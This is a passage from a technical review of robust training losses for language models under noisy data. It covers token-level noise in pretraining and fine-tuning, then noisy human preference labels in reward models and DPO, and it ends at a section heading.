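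Predictable and random errors did similar damage when they appeared in both the context and the targets, but their effects differed when they appeared in only one. Across several models and training lengths, predictable errors raised the loss by 0.06 to 0.09 nats less than random errors when they were only in the targets, and by 0.04 to 0.07 nats more when they were only in the context. On individual windows of held-out text, random errors were more harmful as targets in 99.6% of windows, and predictable errors were more harmful as context in 95.1%. The same pattern held for models trained from scratch and for Qwen3, an already pretrained model that continued training on noisy text. At an error rate of 3%, the differences had the same direction but shrank to 0.03 nats for targets and 0.01 nats for context.

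When the noise is in the targets, the effect follows from the formula for scattered noise. Any probability the model moves to random tokens is wasted, but some of the probability it moves to plausible words goes to words that are correct in other sentences. When the noise is in the context, the model can probably learn to ignore "trombone" because it is obviously out of place. It can't easily detect that "flowers" is an error, so it has to rely a little less on every word, including the correct ones.

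A further experiment supports this account. Yuan and colleagues independently varied how well each replacement word fitted the preceding text and the following text. A better fit with the preceding text always reduced the damage the word did as a target. It slightly reduced the damage the word did as context if the word also fitted the following text, but increased that damage if it didn't.

Text from language models is an extreme case of a predictable error, because a model chooses each token to fit the preceding text. Yuan and colleagues had a GPT-2 model write 32 tokens in the middle of human documents, then returned to the original text. When the model always chose its most probable token, the loss on the first human token afterwards rose by 9.6 nats, compared with 6.4 after 32 random tokens. In training, generated text did more damage than random tokens as context but less as a target.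 When it served as both, it did less damage overall (0.009 to 0.018 nats, against 0.025 to 0.028 for random tokens). A low loss on a passage is therefore poor evidence that the passage is good context.

Changing the loss on a noisy token affects only its role as a target. At best, a robust loss would identify every wrong token and give it no weight. Yuan and colleagues tested this ideal case with predictable errors. They gave the training program the exact locations of the wrong tokens and removed the loss on them, but left them in the context. This repaired none of the damage. On SmolLM2, a family of small open models, the result was about the same as with no intervention. On GPT-2 it was 13% worse, perhaps because removing the loss also discards a tenth of the training targets without supplying the correct words.

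Robust losses should work better on random errors than on predictable ones. Random errors do harm mainly when they are targets, and they are easy to find because the model gives them very low probabilities. Predictable errors are hard to fix and also hard to find, because many correct tokens have a loss of 6.6 nats or more.

Yuan and colleagues then kept every token and every loss, but used the same list of positions to mark the wrong tokens as unreliable. They added this signal to the model's input so that the model could discount those tokens in later predictions. This recovered 39% of the damage on GPT-2 and 41% on SmolLM2, while marking random positions recovered nothing. To use this method, a developer must know which tokens are wrong, and could therefore also delete or correct them.

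## Robust and temperature-adaptive losses on language models

Most robust losses were designed for classifiers. They work less well in pretraining language models because the vocabulary is huge and many contexts have several right continuations. They work better in fine-tuning, the much shorter training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, because the model's predictions are by then accurate enough that a mismatch with a label can suggest that the label is wrong.

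### Two obstacles at a vocabulary of 200,000

Generalised cross-entropy multiplies the gradient of cross-entropy by p^q, where p is the probability the model gives the target token. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens gives each one a probability of about 0.000005, so at q = 0.7, a common setting for images, the first gradients are about 5,000 times weaker than those of cross-entropy.

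Developers usually train language models with Adam, which could partly make up for that. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its size, so a gradient that is equally weak everywhere does less harm than under plain gradient descent. But the gradient isn't equally weak for every token, because a model quickly learns which tokens are common. Suppose it already gives "the" a probability of 0.05 in some context, and a rare surname only 0.000005. The gradient when "the" is the given token is then about 600 times as strong as when the surname is, whereas under cross-entropy the two are nearly equal.

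Lowering q helps, as it did when Staats and colleagues cut it to 0.48 for 1,000 image classes. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, q would have to be about 0.27 to keep the initial gradient about as strong. A wrong token that the model gives a 1% probability would then have 29% of the influence it has under cross-entropy, compared with 4% at q = 0.7, so the loss would give much less protection against wrong labels.

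The other obstacle would remain even with unlimited data. Suppose token k follows a context with frequency rₖ. The expected loss is lowest when Σₖ rₖpₖ^q is highest. At that point, moving a little probability from one token to another can't raise the sum, so rₖpₖ^(q−1) must be the same for every token. For q between 0 and 1 this gives

pₖ ∝ rₖ^(1/(1−q))

as Gushchin, Baranchuk and Korotin (2026) show in *Alpha Diffusion Language Models*. With q = 0.7 the exponent is 3.33, and a real 60/40 choice between two words becomes about 79/21. A token that appears 1% of the time, where another appears 99% of the time, gets a probability of one in 4.5 million. That 1% may be typing errors, or it may be a true fact that few people mention, and the loss shrinks both in the same way.

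The distortion is the same as applying a temperature of 1 − q, here 0.3, to the correct probabilities. A developer can get sharper predictions from an ordinary model by dividing its logits by 0.3, and can go back to the original probabilities at any time.

On the 60/40 choice, the distortion adds 0.098 nats to the log loss. Under cross-entropy, random tokens scattered through the training text would have to make up about 9% of it to add as much. The long blocks of junk in Ru and colleagues' experiments added only about 0.03 nats, even when they made up 20% of the text. At noise levels like these, a strongly bounded loss could easily do more harm than the noise.

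### TempNet's objective and network

A temperature inside the loss avoids the second obstacle, because the model can still match the true frequencies. *To Cool or not to Cool?* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models with TempNet, a small network that predicts a temperature for each context.

The objective is close to Zhu and colleagues' adaptive loss for classifiers. It also looks for the worst-case weights over the competing tokens, but it puts a hard limit ρ on how far those weights may be from uniform, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Working out the weights leaves a minimisation over the temperature T:

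L = min over T ≥ T₀ of T ln[(1/K) Σₖ exp((zₖ − z_y)/T)] + Tρ

Here K is the size of the vocabulary, z_y the logit of the given token and T₀ the lowest temperature allowed. The derivative with respect to T is ρ − KL(p, uniform), where p is the model's prediction at temperature T. The best temperature is the one at which the divergence equals ρ, unless that temperature is below T₀. At that temperature, the prediction has an entropy of ln K − ρ. With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and ρ = 10, the entropy is 0.8 nats, so the prediction is about as uncertain as a choice between two or three equally likely tokens.

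An exact solution would therefore give every context the same entropy, flattening confident predictions and sharpening uncertain ones. As with the adaptive loss for classifiers without a margin, the temperature doesn't depend on which token is given as the label.

Qiu and colleagues call this loss robust because it guards against the worst weighting of the competing tokens but, like the version for classifiers, it doesn't limit the influence of a wrong label.

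Qiu and colleagues give a fast way to solve for the best temperature separately at every token, but they warn against fitting temperatures example by example. Training data contain misspelled words and captions that don't match their images, and the loss raises the scores of those wrong targets too. They think individually fitted temperatures would make this worse, because there would be as many temperatures as examples.

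TempNet instead shares one set of parameters across all contexts. It takes the language model's logits, scales them to a fixed length, and passes them through two layers that reduce them to 256 numbers. A pooling layer then combines these numbers using a formula modelled on the one for the exact best temperature. A final function keeps the resulting temperature between 0.001 and 2. TempNet's gradients don't flow back through its input, so it affects the language model only through the temperature. For the smallest GPT-2, it adds 12.9 million parameters, about 10% of the model's size, and makes training about 6% slower. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it increases the parameter count by 0.12%.

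### What TempNet achieved in training from scratch

Qiu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters on OpenWebText2, a collection of 17 million web documents. They measured accuracy on five multiple-choice common-sense reasoning tests and perplexity on Wikitext, a set of Wikipedia articles. They also tested the objective and the network separately.

| Loss | Temperature | Average accuracy | Wikitext perplexity |
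|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Fixed at 1 | 31.4% | 49.9 |
| Worst-case loss | Solved for each token | 31.8% | 49.1 |
| Cross-entropy | TempNet | 31.8% | 48.6 |
| Worst-case loss | TempNet | 32.2% | 47.3 |

Perplexity fell from 49.9 to 47.3, a drop of 0.05 nats per word, and most of that drop required both parts. Solving for the temperature token by token gained less than a third as much. This is consistent with the warning about individual temperatures, but it doesn't show that wrong labels caused the smaller gain.

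The accuracy gains are weak evidence. The largest gain was from 16.5% to 18.1% on a set of hard science questions, with an error bar of 1.1 points on each figure. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible ending to a short text, both models scored about 26.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Other ablations show that TempNet's benefit depends on details of its loss and architecture. When Qiu and colleagues removed ρ from the loss, the temperatures all rose to the upper limit of 2, and perplexity was 49.6, hardly better than without TempNet. The temperatures rose because, without ρ, the derivative of the loss with respect to temperature is negative for any prediction that isn't uniform, so a higher temperature always lowers the loss. A stripped-down TempNet, with only the pooling layer and unscaled logits, gave a perplexity of 51.4, worse than without TempNet.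 Replacing TempNet's pooling layer with an ordinary one gave 48.6.

Adding a TempNet to the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA2, with the model's own weights frozen, raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 57.0% to 61.7%, well outside the error bars. Perplexity on the last-word test LAMBADA improved from 4.0 to 3.2. But perplexity on Wikitext worsened from 11.4 to 12.2, and from 10.0 to 11.1 in the 13-billion-parameter version.

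A likely reason is that TempNet mostly sharpened the predictions, with average temperatures of about 0.8. Sharpening helps when the context nearly determines the answer, as in LAMBADA, but hurts overall on ordinary text, where a pretrained model's probabilities are usually about right. A model trained together with TempNet can adjust its logits to the temperatures, which a frozen model can't do.

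TempNet's temperatures also don't follow the objective very closely. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the divergence from uniform can't exceed ln 32,000, or 10.4. In one experiment ρ was 10.5, which is above that limit, so the exact solution is the lowest temperature allowed, 0.001, but TempNet's average was 0.69. Its design and limited training evidently affect the temperatures as much as the loss does.

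### TempNet on altered captions

The only direct test of wrong labels used models that match images with text. These models are trained contrastively to rate an image as more similar to its own caption than to other captions, so a caption that doesn't fit its image acts as a wrong label. Qiu and colleagues altered 5%, 10% or 15% of the captions in a collection of nearly three million web images, either deleting one word or replacing it with the word "random". They compared TempNet with an earlier method that stores a separate temperature for every image and caption.

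TempNet held up better than the earlier method as the noise increased, and the stored temperatures suggest why. At 15% noise, the earlier method gave extremely low temperatures to almost all the altered examples with common subjects. These examples should have high temperatures because many other captions nearly fit them, and TempNet kept their temperatures higher. This is the best evidence for the warning about individual temperatures. However, TempNet was already ahead without added noise (it found the right image for a caption 24.8% of the time, against 23.3%), and a caption with one altered word is still mostly right.

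These results do not show that TempNet protects a large pretraining run from errors in its data, because the language model trained from scratch had only 125 million parameters and its training text contained no deliberately added errors.

### A reshaped loss at a larger scale

A much larger experiment suggests that changing the pretraining loss is at least feasible. Wu and colleagues, who treat cross-entropy as a reward of 1/p for predicting the right token, changed that reward to

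(1/p)^((1−p)^β)

and pretrained models on 500 billion tokens. The models ranged from 1 billion to 20 billion parameters, although the largest used only about a billion of them for any one token. At β = 0 the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Negative values sharpen the model's predictions and positive ones flatten them.

Final perplexity was similar across all settings. The sharper setting, β = −0.25, improved most on other benchmarks as the models grew, and it also gave better results after reinforcement learning on mathematics. But it would hardly change the effect of wrong tokens, because it doesn't reduce the influence of unlikely tokens. A token to which the model assigns 50% probability has 14% more influence than under cross-entropy, while a token at 1% has 1% more. The sharper predictions therefore come from extra weight on tokens to which the model already assigns substantial probability.

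### Skipping text that the model finds unlikely

Truncation is cruder than a bounded loss because it ignores suspicious examples entirely. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, used it to stop models from inventing facts in headlines. They read 300 headlines from Gigaword, a large collection of news articles, and found that 35% contained something the model couldn't have known from the article text, such as the day of the week. A model can lower its log loss on these headlines only by learning to make up days and places. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3 nats, compared with 20.5 for the others. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 nats contained unsupported facts.

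The method trains the model normally at first, because early losses are a poor guide to which examples are bad. It then tracks the losses of recent examples and skips any example whose loss is among the highest. In the Gigaword experiments, it skipped 60% of examples. Even if every bad headline had a higher loss than every good one, at least a quarter of all the headlines would have been good ones that it skipped.

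The headlines' quality rose from 0.58 to 0.70, on a scale where 1 means that raters can't tell them from human writing, while their diversity fell from 0.98 to 0.88 on a similar scale. When Kang and Hashimoto also kept only the outputs to which the model assigned the highest probability, raters scored them 3.79 for factual accuracy, above the human headlines' 3.63. This may be partly because many of the human headlines contain facts from outside the article.

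The theory behind the method guarantees nothing in this setting. It bounds the square of the total variation distance between the model's text and human text. This distance measures how easily an ideal judge could tell the two apart, and it is never more than 1. The bound includes the term 2c + c², where c is the share of examples skipped. At c = 0.6 this term alone is 1.56, which is more than the squared distance can ever be.

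A high loss can also mean that many continuations were possible and the author picked one of them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Error Norm Truncation*, therefore looked at the whole prediction. Their error norm is the length of the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label:

√((1 − p_y)² + Σₖ≠y pₖ²)

Suppose the model gives the token in the text a probability of 1%. If the remaining 99% is spread evenly over 99 other tokens, the error norm, which is the Euclidean distance between the predicted distribution and the one-hot target, is 0.99. If it is all on one other token, the norm is 1.40, close to the maximum of √2. The log loss is 4.6 nats in both cases, but the model confidently contradicts the text only in the second. Skipping tokens whose error norm exceeds a threshold somewhat higher than 1 removes such contradictions and keeps tokens for which the model spreads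 its probability over many options.

This threshold also determines when skipping begins. An untrained model spreads its probability thinly, so every error norm is about 1 and nothing gets skipped. In a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters, the highest norms began to stand out after about 500 training steps.

Trained from scratch on WikiText-103, a larger set of Wikipedia articles, this model reached a held-out perplexity of 25.9 with cross-entropy, 24.6 with loss truncation and 24.3 with an error-norm threshold. But Wikipedia is fairly clean, and the model was trained on the same articles five times, so some of the gain may come from limiting overfitting in general.

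A translation experiment with added errors is more informative. Its data consisted of a million English sentences with French translations, plus added pairs in which the "translation" was a copy of the English sentence. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Bad pairs added, relative to clean pairs | Cross-entropy | Loss truncation | Error norm |
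|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | 36.5 | 36.7 |
| 10% | 34.9 | 33.2 | 33.3 |
| 20% | 33.2 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| 30% | 30.6 | 31.5 | 33.3 |
| 50% | 28.6 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

The error norm clearly helped with heavy noise. At 10% noise, however, all the methods that discount suspicious text did worse than plain cross-entropy, including a third one that weights each token by its probability. Even 10% is a lot of noise for a filtered web collection, so the error norm made results worse at the most realistic level in the table. The ranking may depend partly on chance, since the model trained with cross-entropy did slightly better with 40% bad pairs than with 30%.

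### Where sharper predictions are the aim

The distortion that makes generalised cross-entropy poorly suited to ordinary pretraining can be useful in diffusion language models. These models start from a text with many tokens hidden and fill in several at each step, choosing each token independently of the others. Suppose a gap should read "I am" 40% of the time and otherwise "he is" or "she is". Cross-entropy trains the model to match the word frequencies at each position separately, so 48% of the results are combinations such as "I is" and "he am".

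Gushchin and colleagues apply generalised cross-entropy to the probability of the whole gap, which is the product of its token probabilities. In this example, the best prediction with the parameter at 0.5 allows only "he is" and "she is". With the parameter at 1, it is always "I am". Applying the loss to each token separately with the parameter at 1 produces "I is", because "I" and "is" are the most common tokens at their positions.

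They trained models to solve school mathematics problems by writing short programs. When the model could make only four passes over each answer, the loss on whole gaps gave 34.6% accuracy, and the best version of the token-by-token loss gave 19.9%. The advantage of sharpening shrank with more passes. With 16 passes, the sharpening setting that had been best at four scored 40.6%, while a milder setting scored 49.2%.

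They then fine-tuned SDAR-1.7B, a pretrained diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters. On two mathematics benchmarks, its accuracy was about a point higher than with cross-entropy, and it produced 27% to 32% more tokens per pass. On programming tasks, versions of cross-entropy still reached the highest peak accuracy.

Gushchin and colleagues use their loss for speed and don't address label noise, but they ran into the same slow start. The loss gives little weight to examples whose tokens have low probabilities, so they begin from a model that has already learned to fill gaps in text.

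### Fine-tuning a model that already knows the subject

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, tested the same family of losses on ordinary pretrained language models. They mostly compared cross-entropy with 1 − p, which is generalised cross-entropy at q = 1. They measured a model's knowledge of a subject by the average probability it assigned to the training tokens before fine-tuning.

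| Training data and model | Average probability before | Cross-entropy | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Mathematics, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | about 0.50 | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2% | 0.0% |

(The puzzles use words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters, which are rare in pretraining text.)

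Discounting unlikely tokens helped a great deal in mathematics, made little difference in medicine and prevented the model from learning the puzzles at all. When Li and colleagues varied q, accuracy in mathematics rose until q was about 1 and then stayed level. Accuracy on the puzzles was highest when q was 0.1, the lowest value they tried, and had collapsed by the time q reached 1. In general instruction training, the better loss depended on model size, with cross-entropy ahead at 3 billion parameters and 1 − p ahead at 14 billion.

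A small fraction of tokens caused most of the harm from cross-entropy in mathematics. Cross-entropy training that skipped tokens below 20% probability raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score to 38.2%, higher than the 1 − p loss did. In a smaller model, the least likely 10% of tokens caused most of the harm. Li and colleagues regard those tokens as noise. Some presumably are errors, but a correct solution written in an unfamiliar style also contains many unlikely tokens, and training a strong model to copy that style could disrupt methods that already work.

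Their theory also predicts this reversal, but under strong assumptions. It covers only the first instant of training in a simplified setting, and represents a weak model as one that gives every token the same probability.

### When the model is confident and the data disagree

In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied why fine-tuning on one subject makes a model worse at others. They suspected that the cause was tokens they call confident conflicts, where the model's prediction has low entropy but gives the actual token a low probability. For example, a model may confidently predict "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron". The cross-entropy gradient on such a token is close to its maximum, and following it may overwrite something the model uses elsewhere.

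In a first experiment, they skipped the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both entropy and probability, which nearly eliminated the loss of general ability. Their full method keeps every token but multiplies its cross-entropy by the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens, divided by ln 20 so that the weight lies between 0 and 1. The weight is 0.07 if a model gives one token 97% and spreads the rest evenly over 19 others, and 0.77 if it gives ten tokens 10% each.

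They then fine-tuned three models on mathematics. Each cell below gives the average score on mathematics, followed by the average on general tests.

| Fine-tuning loss | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-32B | GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 68.3 / 81.1 | 43.8 / 84.8 | 34.5 / 76.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 69.4 / 76.5 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 |
| Weighted by entropy | 69.3 / 80.1 | 65.5 / 83.7 | 39.4 / 72.7 |
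| Weighted by probability | 63.5 / 78.1 | 55.3 / 80.7 | 36.4 / 68.2 |

Weighting by entropy kept nearly all the gain in mathematics and prevented between a third and four fifths of the general decline. The method in the last row did worse than cross-entropy in all three models, by 4 to 11 points. This result is harder to explain, because Li and colleagues describe the method as essentially equivalent to their 1 − p loss, which had done so well on mathematics.

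The training data probably account for much of the difference. Diao and colleagues had a much larger model write the solutions and kept only those with correct answers, so unlikely tokens were more often steps worth learning and less often mistakes. If so, a discounting loss helps only when the model knows the subject and the unlikely tokens are mostly bad. The mathematics averages are noisy, because two of the three tests have only 30 problems each, but a lower score in all three models is unlikely to be chance.

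The entropy experiment used clean data, so it hardly tests whether the method resists wrong labels. It does show that a model can skip tokens that conflict with its confident predictions and keep its other abilities. Yu, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested resistance to noise in *Probability-Entropy Calibration* by inserting noise tokens into fine-tuning text. Entropy weighting placed 55% of the inserted tokens in the top tenth of all tokens by weight, compared with 40% for probability weighting and an expected 10% for random weights. Entropy weighting protects against an error only where the model is confident of something else. Noise often appears where the model is unsure, and the method gives those tokens high weight.

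Yu and colleagues propose weighting each token by comparing its rank among the model's candidates with the rank expected from the model's own uncertainty. This brought the share of inserted tokens down to 26%, still well above chance. Their method also treats confident conflicts the opposite way from Diao and colleagues' method. A token that the model ranks 100th, where the expected rank is 1.1, gets a weight of about 1.7, so the model learns more from it than under cross-entropy.

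Yu and colleagues see such tokens as the model's mistakes that most need correcting, and they report better results in mathematics and programming. Both groups could be right about their own data. When a model confidently predicts a different token from the one in the text, either the model or the text is wrong, and the model's probabilities can't show which.

### Implications for training from scratch

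The fine-tuning experiments all began with a capable model, so we can only infer what these results imply for pretraining. A model at the start of pretraining is even further towards the weak end than the models were on the puzzles, with an average probability of 0.000005 instead of 0.01. Its predictions are also close to uniform, as Li and colleagues assume in their theory of weak models. Cross-entropy therefore looks like the right loss for at least the early part of a run. Kang and Hashimoto reached the same conclusion for headlines when they chose to train normally before skipping anything.

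Li and colleagues suggest that discounting losses may help late in pretraining, when the model is strong and web text still contains plenty of junk. They haven't tested this, and it may not work. In fine-tuning, the model mostly needs to use what it already knows, but in pretraining it is learning facts, and a new fact usually appears as an unlikely token. At q = 0.7, a name the model gives a probability of 0.1% has less than 1% of the influence it would have under cross-entropy, so it would take about 126 mentions to match the initial effect of one.

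The possible benefit of changing the loss is also limited, because large models have little opportunity to memorise individual errors. It is limited further because a changed loss leaves plausible wrong words in the context, which is where Yuan and colleagues found that they cause harm.

If a developer wants to try a modified loss late in pretraining, skipping only the tokens that contradict a confident prediction is probably safer than giving less weight to every unlikely token, because the model can still learn names and dates it is unsure of. But this loss would also skip correct tokens when a fact has changed, such as the name of a new prime minister when the model confidently predicts the old one. A trial should therefore measure recall of rare and recently changed facts separately, because they make up too few tokens to affect the average loss much.

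## Noisy preferences, rewards and labels from weaker models

In the final stage of training a language model, developers usually train it on judgments of answers. A person may pick the better of two answers, a program may compare an answer with a key, or a weaker model may supply the labels. All three make mistakes. These datasets are small compared with pretraining text, so developers often train on them for several passes, and the model can fit individual errors, as image classifiers do.

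### The pair that people compare once

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, to these comparisons, and then train the language model to write answers with high scores. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that answer a beats answer b with probability

σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

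The Bradley-Terry model is a softmax over two classes with the rewards as logits, and it is trained with cross-entropy loss. If response a beats response b in 7 of 10 comparisons, the loss is lowest when σ(r_a − r_b) is 0.7, which requires a reward gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If people compare the pair only once, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the winner's reward minus the loser's. This loss keeps falling as z grows, so no finite gap minimizes it, whether or not the judgment was right.

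Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The third answer wins that comparison with probability 27%, and the fitted reward model then ranks it infinitely far above the best one. A language model trained to maximise this reward will always give the third answer. With ten such answers, each compared once with the best one, the chance that at least one of them wins is 96%, and maximising the reward selects the ones that got lucky. (Nobody need have made a mistake here, since the Bradley–Terry model treats an upset as chance. A careless click has the same effect.)

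Real reward models share their parameters across answers, so they can't set the reward gap between every two answers independently, but they still overfit. A reward model's held-out loss can rise after one pass through the comparisons, which researchers noticed in 2022, as Zhu and colleagues recount. Optimising a language model too far against a learned reward can also lower the true reward, in line with Goodhart's law.

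### Softening the labels during training

Stopping after one pass limits the damage, but it can leave the reward model far from the right gap even on pairs with plenty of comparisons. Iterative data smoothing, the remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, changes the labels as training goes on. Each comparison starts with a label y = 1 for the recorded winner. After every pass, the method moves the label part of the way towards the model's own prediction p:

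y ← (1 − s) · y + s · p

Suppose that s is 0.7 and that the model gives the recorded winner a 60% chance after the first pass. The label drops from 1 to 0.72, and the push on the reward gap, y − p, drops from 0.40 to 0.12. In theory, with a suitably small s, the rewards of a frequently compared pair come to match the observed frequencies before the labels change much. For a pair with a single comparison, the label drifts to the model's initial 50% before the gap grows much.

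The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but the human labels were replaced with ones drawn from a 6-billion-parameter reward model so that the true rewards were known. Ordinary reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while the held-out loss of those trained with smoothing kept falling. When a language model was trained against an ordinary reward model, its true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps, whereas with smoothing it kept rising.

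The theory doesn't really cover these experiments, because it applies when s times the number of passes is much less than one, and s was 0.7 for each pass. In their equations, smoothing indefinitely brings the gap to zero for every pair, however many comparisons the pair has. They also returned to the best checkpoint on held-out data after each pass, so part of the benefit may come from that selection.

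Zhu and colleagues attribute the overfitting to chance variation in the comparisons, and say that bias may also contribute. Smoothing can do little about bias. If raters consistently prefer the worse answer, the model learns to predict that preference, so smoothing hardly changes the labels.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It treats β ln(π/π_ref) as an answer's reward. Here π is the probability that the model gives the answer, π_ref is the probability under a reference model (usually a copy from before this training), and β is a constant, often 0.1. For a winner w and a loser l, the loss is

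L = −ln σ(β ln[π(w)/π_ref(w)] − β ln[π(l)/π_ref(l)])

This has the same form as the reward model's loss, so DPO has the same problem. To match a win rate of 7 in 10, the model has to raise the odds of the winner over the loser by a factor of e^(0.85/0.1), or about 4,800. To fit a single comparison perfectly, it would have to raise them without limit. Reinforcement learning from human feedback normally includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and DPO's β comes from that penalty. But β only converts reward gaps into probability ratios, so it can't keep the ratio finite when the gap is infinite.

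*ROPO* (2024) reports that with 20% or 40% of the comparisons flipped, DPO generally did worse after the second and third passes than after the first.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Suppose that raters flip every comparison with the same known probability e. Write ℓ(z) for the loss when the recorded winner leads by z, and ℓ(−z) for the loss with the two answers swapped. A corrected loss c should equal, on average over the flips, the ordinary loss on the true label:

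(1 − e) · c(z) + e · c(−z) = ℓ(z)

(1 − e) · c(−z) + e · c(z) = ℓ(−z)

Multiply the first equation by 1 − e and the second by e, then subtract. The terms in c(−z) cancel, and since (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, this leaves

c(z) = [(1 − e) · ℓ(z) − e · ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2e)

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply this correction to DPO. At e = 0.1, the weights on the two losses are 1.125 and −0.125. At e = 0.4 they are 3 and −2, so a few unlucky comparisons can have a large effect. At e = 0.5 the formula breaks down because the labels carry no information. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the policy's shortfall that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e) and shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. A developer would need 25 times as many comparisons at e = 0.4 to get the same guarantee as with clean labels.

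For cross-entropy, ℓ(−z) − ℓ(z) is simply z, so the corrected loss is

c(z) = ℓ(z) − e · z/(1 − 2e)

The corrected loss is right on average, but it makes the problem of the single comparison worse. As the gap grows, the ordinary loss levels off at zero, while the corrected loss falls without limit. At e = 0.1, its push towards the recorded winner never drops below 0.125, however confident the model is.

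Label smoothing, which researchers call conservative DPO in this setting, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one:

(1 − e) · ℓ(z) + e · ℓ(−z)

The two methods pull in opposite directions. The table shows the reward gap at which each loss is lowest, with e = 0.1.

| Loss | 7 wins in 10 | 1 win in 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.85 | Infinite |
| Loss correction | 1.10 | Infinite |
| Label smoothing | 0.66 | 2.20 |

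Flipped labels pull the observed share of wins towards 50%, and loss correction undoes this. If one response wins 70% of many comparisons with another, and raters flip 10% of the labels, loss correction recovers the true rate of 75%. Label smoothing pulls the model's predictions further towards 50%, but stops the model from becoming certain because of one judgment.

If a developer misjudges the flip rate, loss correction gets the strength of preferences wrong. With an observed share of wins q and an assumed flip rate e, the corrected model predicts (q − e)/(1 − 2e). In the example, assuming a rate of 20% instead of 10% gives 83%, and assuming 30% gives 100%, which means an infinite gap even with unlimited data. Assuming a rate below the true one makes the preference too weak. With many comparisons, the same answer still ranks first for any assumed rate below 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to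 Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, which gives corrected probabilities from 72% to 83% in this example.

Experimental evidence that the correction helps is mixed. *Provably Robust DPO* reports that the correction clearly outperforms both ordinary DPO and label smoothing, including with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In *ROPO*'s experiments, neither the correction nor label smoothing helped reliably.

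### Symmetric losses for comparisons

With two answers, a loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is constant, where z is the margin by which the model favors the recorded winner. Given unlimited data, uniform noise then leaves the best model unchanged, so training needs no estimate of the flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such losses in DPO. One of them is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), which equals one minus the probability of the recorded winner, or half the mean absolute error.

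The drawback is that the model no longer learns how strong a preference is. If one answer wins 7 of 10 comparisons, the sigmoid loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers is infinite. Nishimori and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a reward that ranks all answers correctly is enough for the trained model to improve on the reference model.

Symmetric losses don't have their usual slow start when training on comparisons. A comparison has only two classes, and DPO begins with the model equal to its reference, so the predicted probability p starts at 50% for every comparison. The gradient of the sigmoid loss, p(1 − p), is largest at that point.

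In a first test, networks had to learn which of two handwritten digits was larger from 10,000 comparisons. With 30% of the labels flipped, the sigmoid loss gave 80.9% accuracy after 100 passes through the data, and cross-entropy gave 66.2%. With no labels flipped, the accuracies were 91.2% and 89.8%.

The gains were smaller for a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 20,000 comparisons. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's answer to a reference answer on two collections of comparisons, Anthropic's (HH) and UltraFeedback (UF).

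| Method | HH, no flips | HH, 40% flips | UF, no flips | UF, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Label smoothing | 84.3% | 79.7% | 60.2% | 54.4% |
| Loss correction, true rate | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss only | 86.3% | 81.2% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Sigmoid loss | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Loss correction did no better than plain DPO, even when given the true flip rate. DPO lost only about five points at 40% noise, probably because training made a single pass over the data, which left little chance to memorise individual flips. The sigmoid loss helped most, but about half of its advantage at 40% noise was present without any added flips. That could reflect errors in the original labels, or the loss may suit this kind of training.

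Raters may also err in one direction, for example by favouring answers from GPT-4 over those from GPT-3. Nishimori and colleagues prove that one-sided errors are equivalent to evenly spread errors at the same average rate, because swapping the order of two answers swaps the label. If the first answer is better in 80% of pairs and raters get half of the remaining 20% wrong, the average error rate is 10%. But their analysis assumes that the chance of an error doesn't depend on the answers. A language model can recognise GPT-4's style, so it can learn to favour that style whichever order the answers come in.

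### Finding the flipped comparisons

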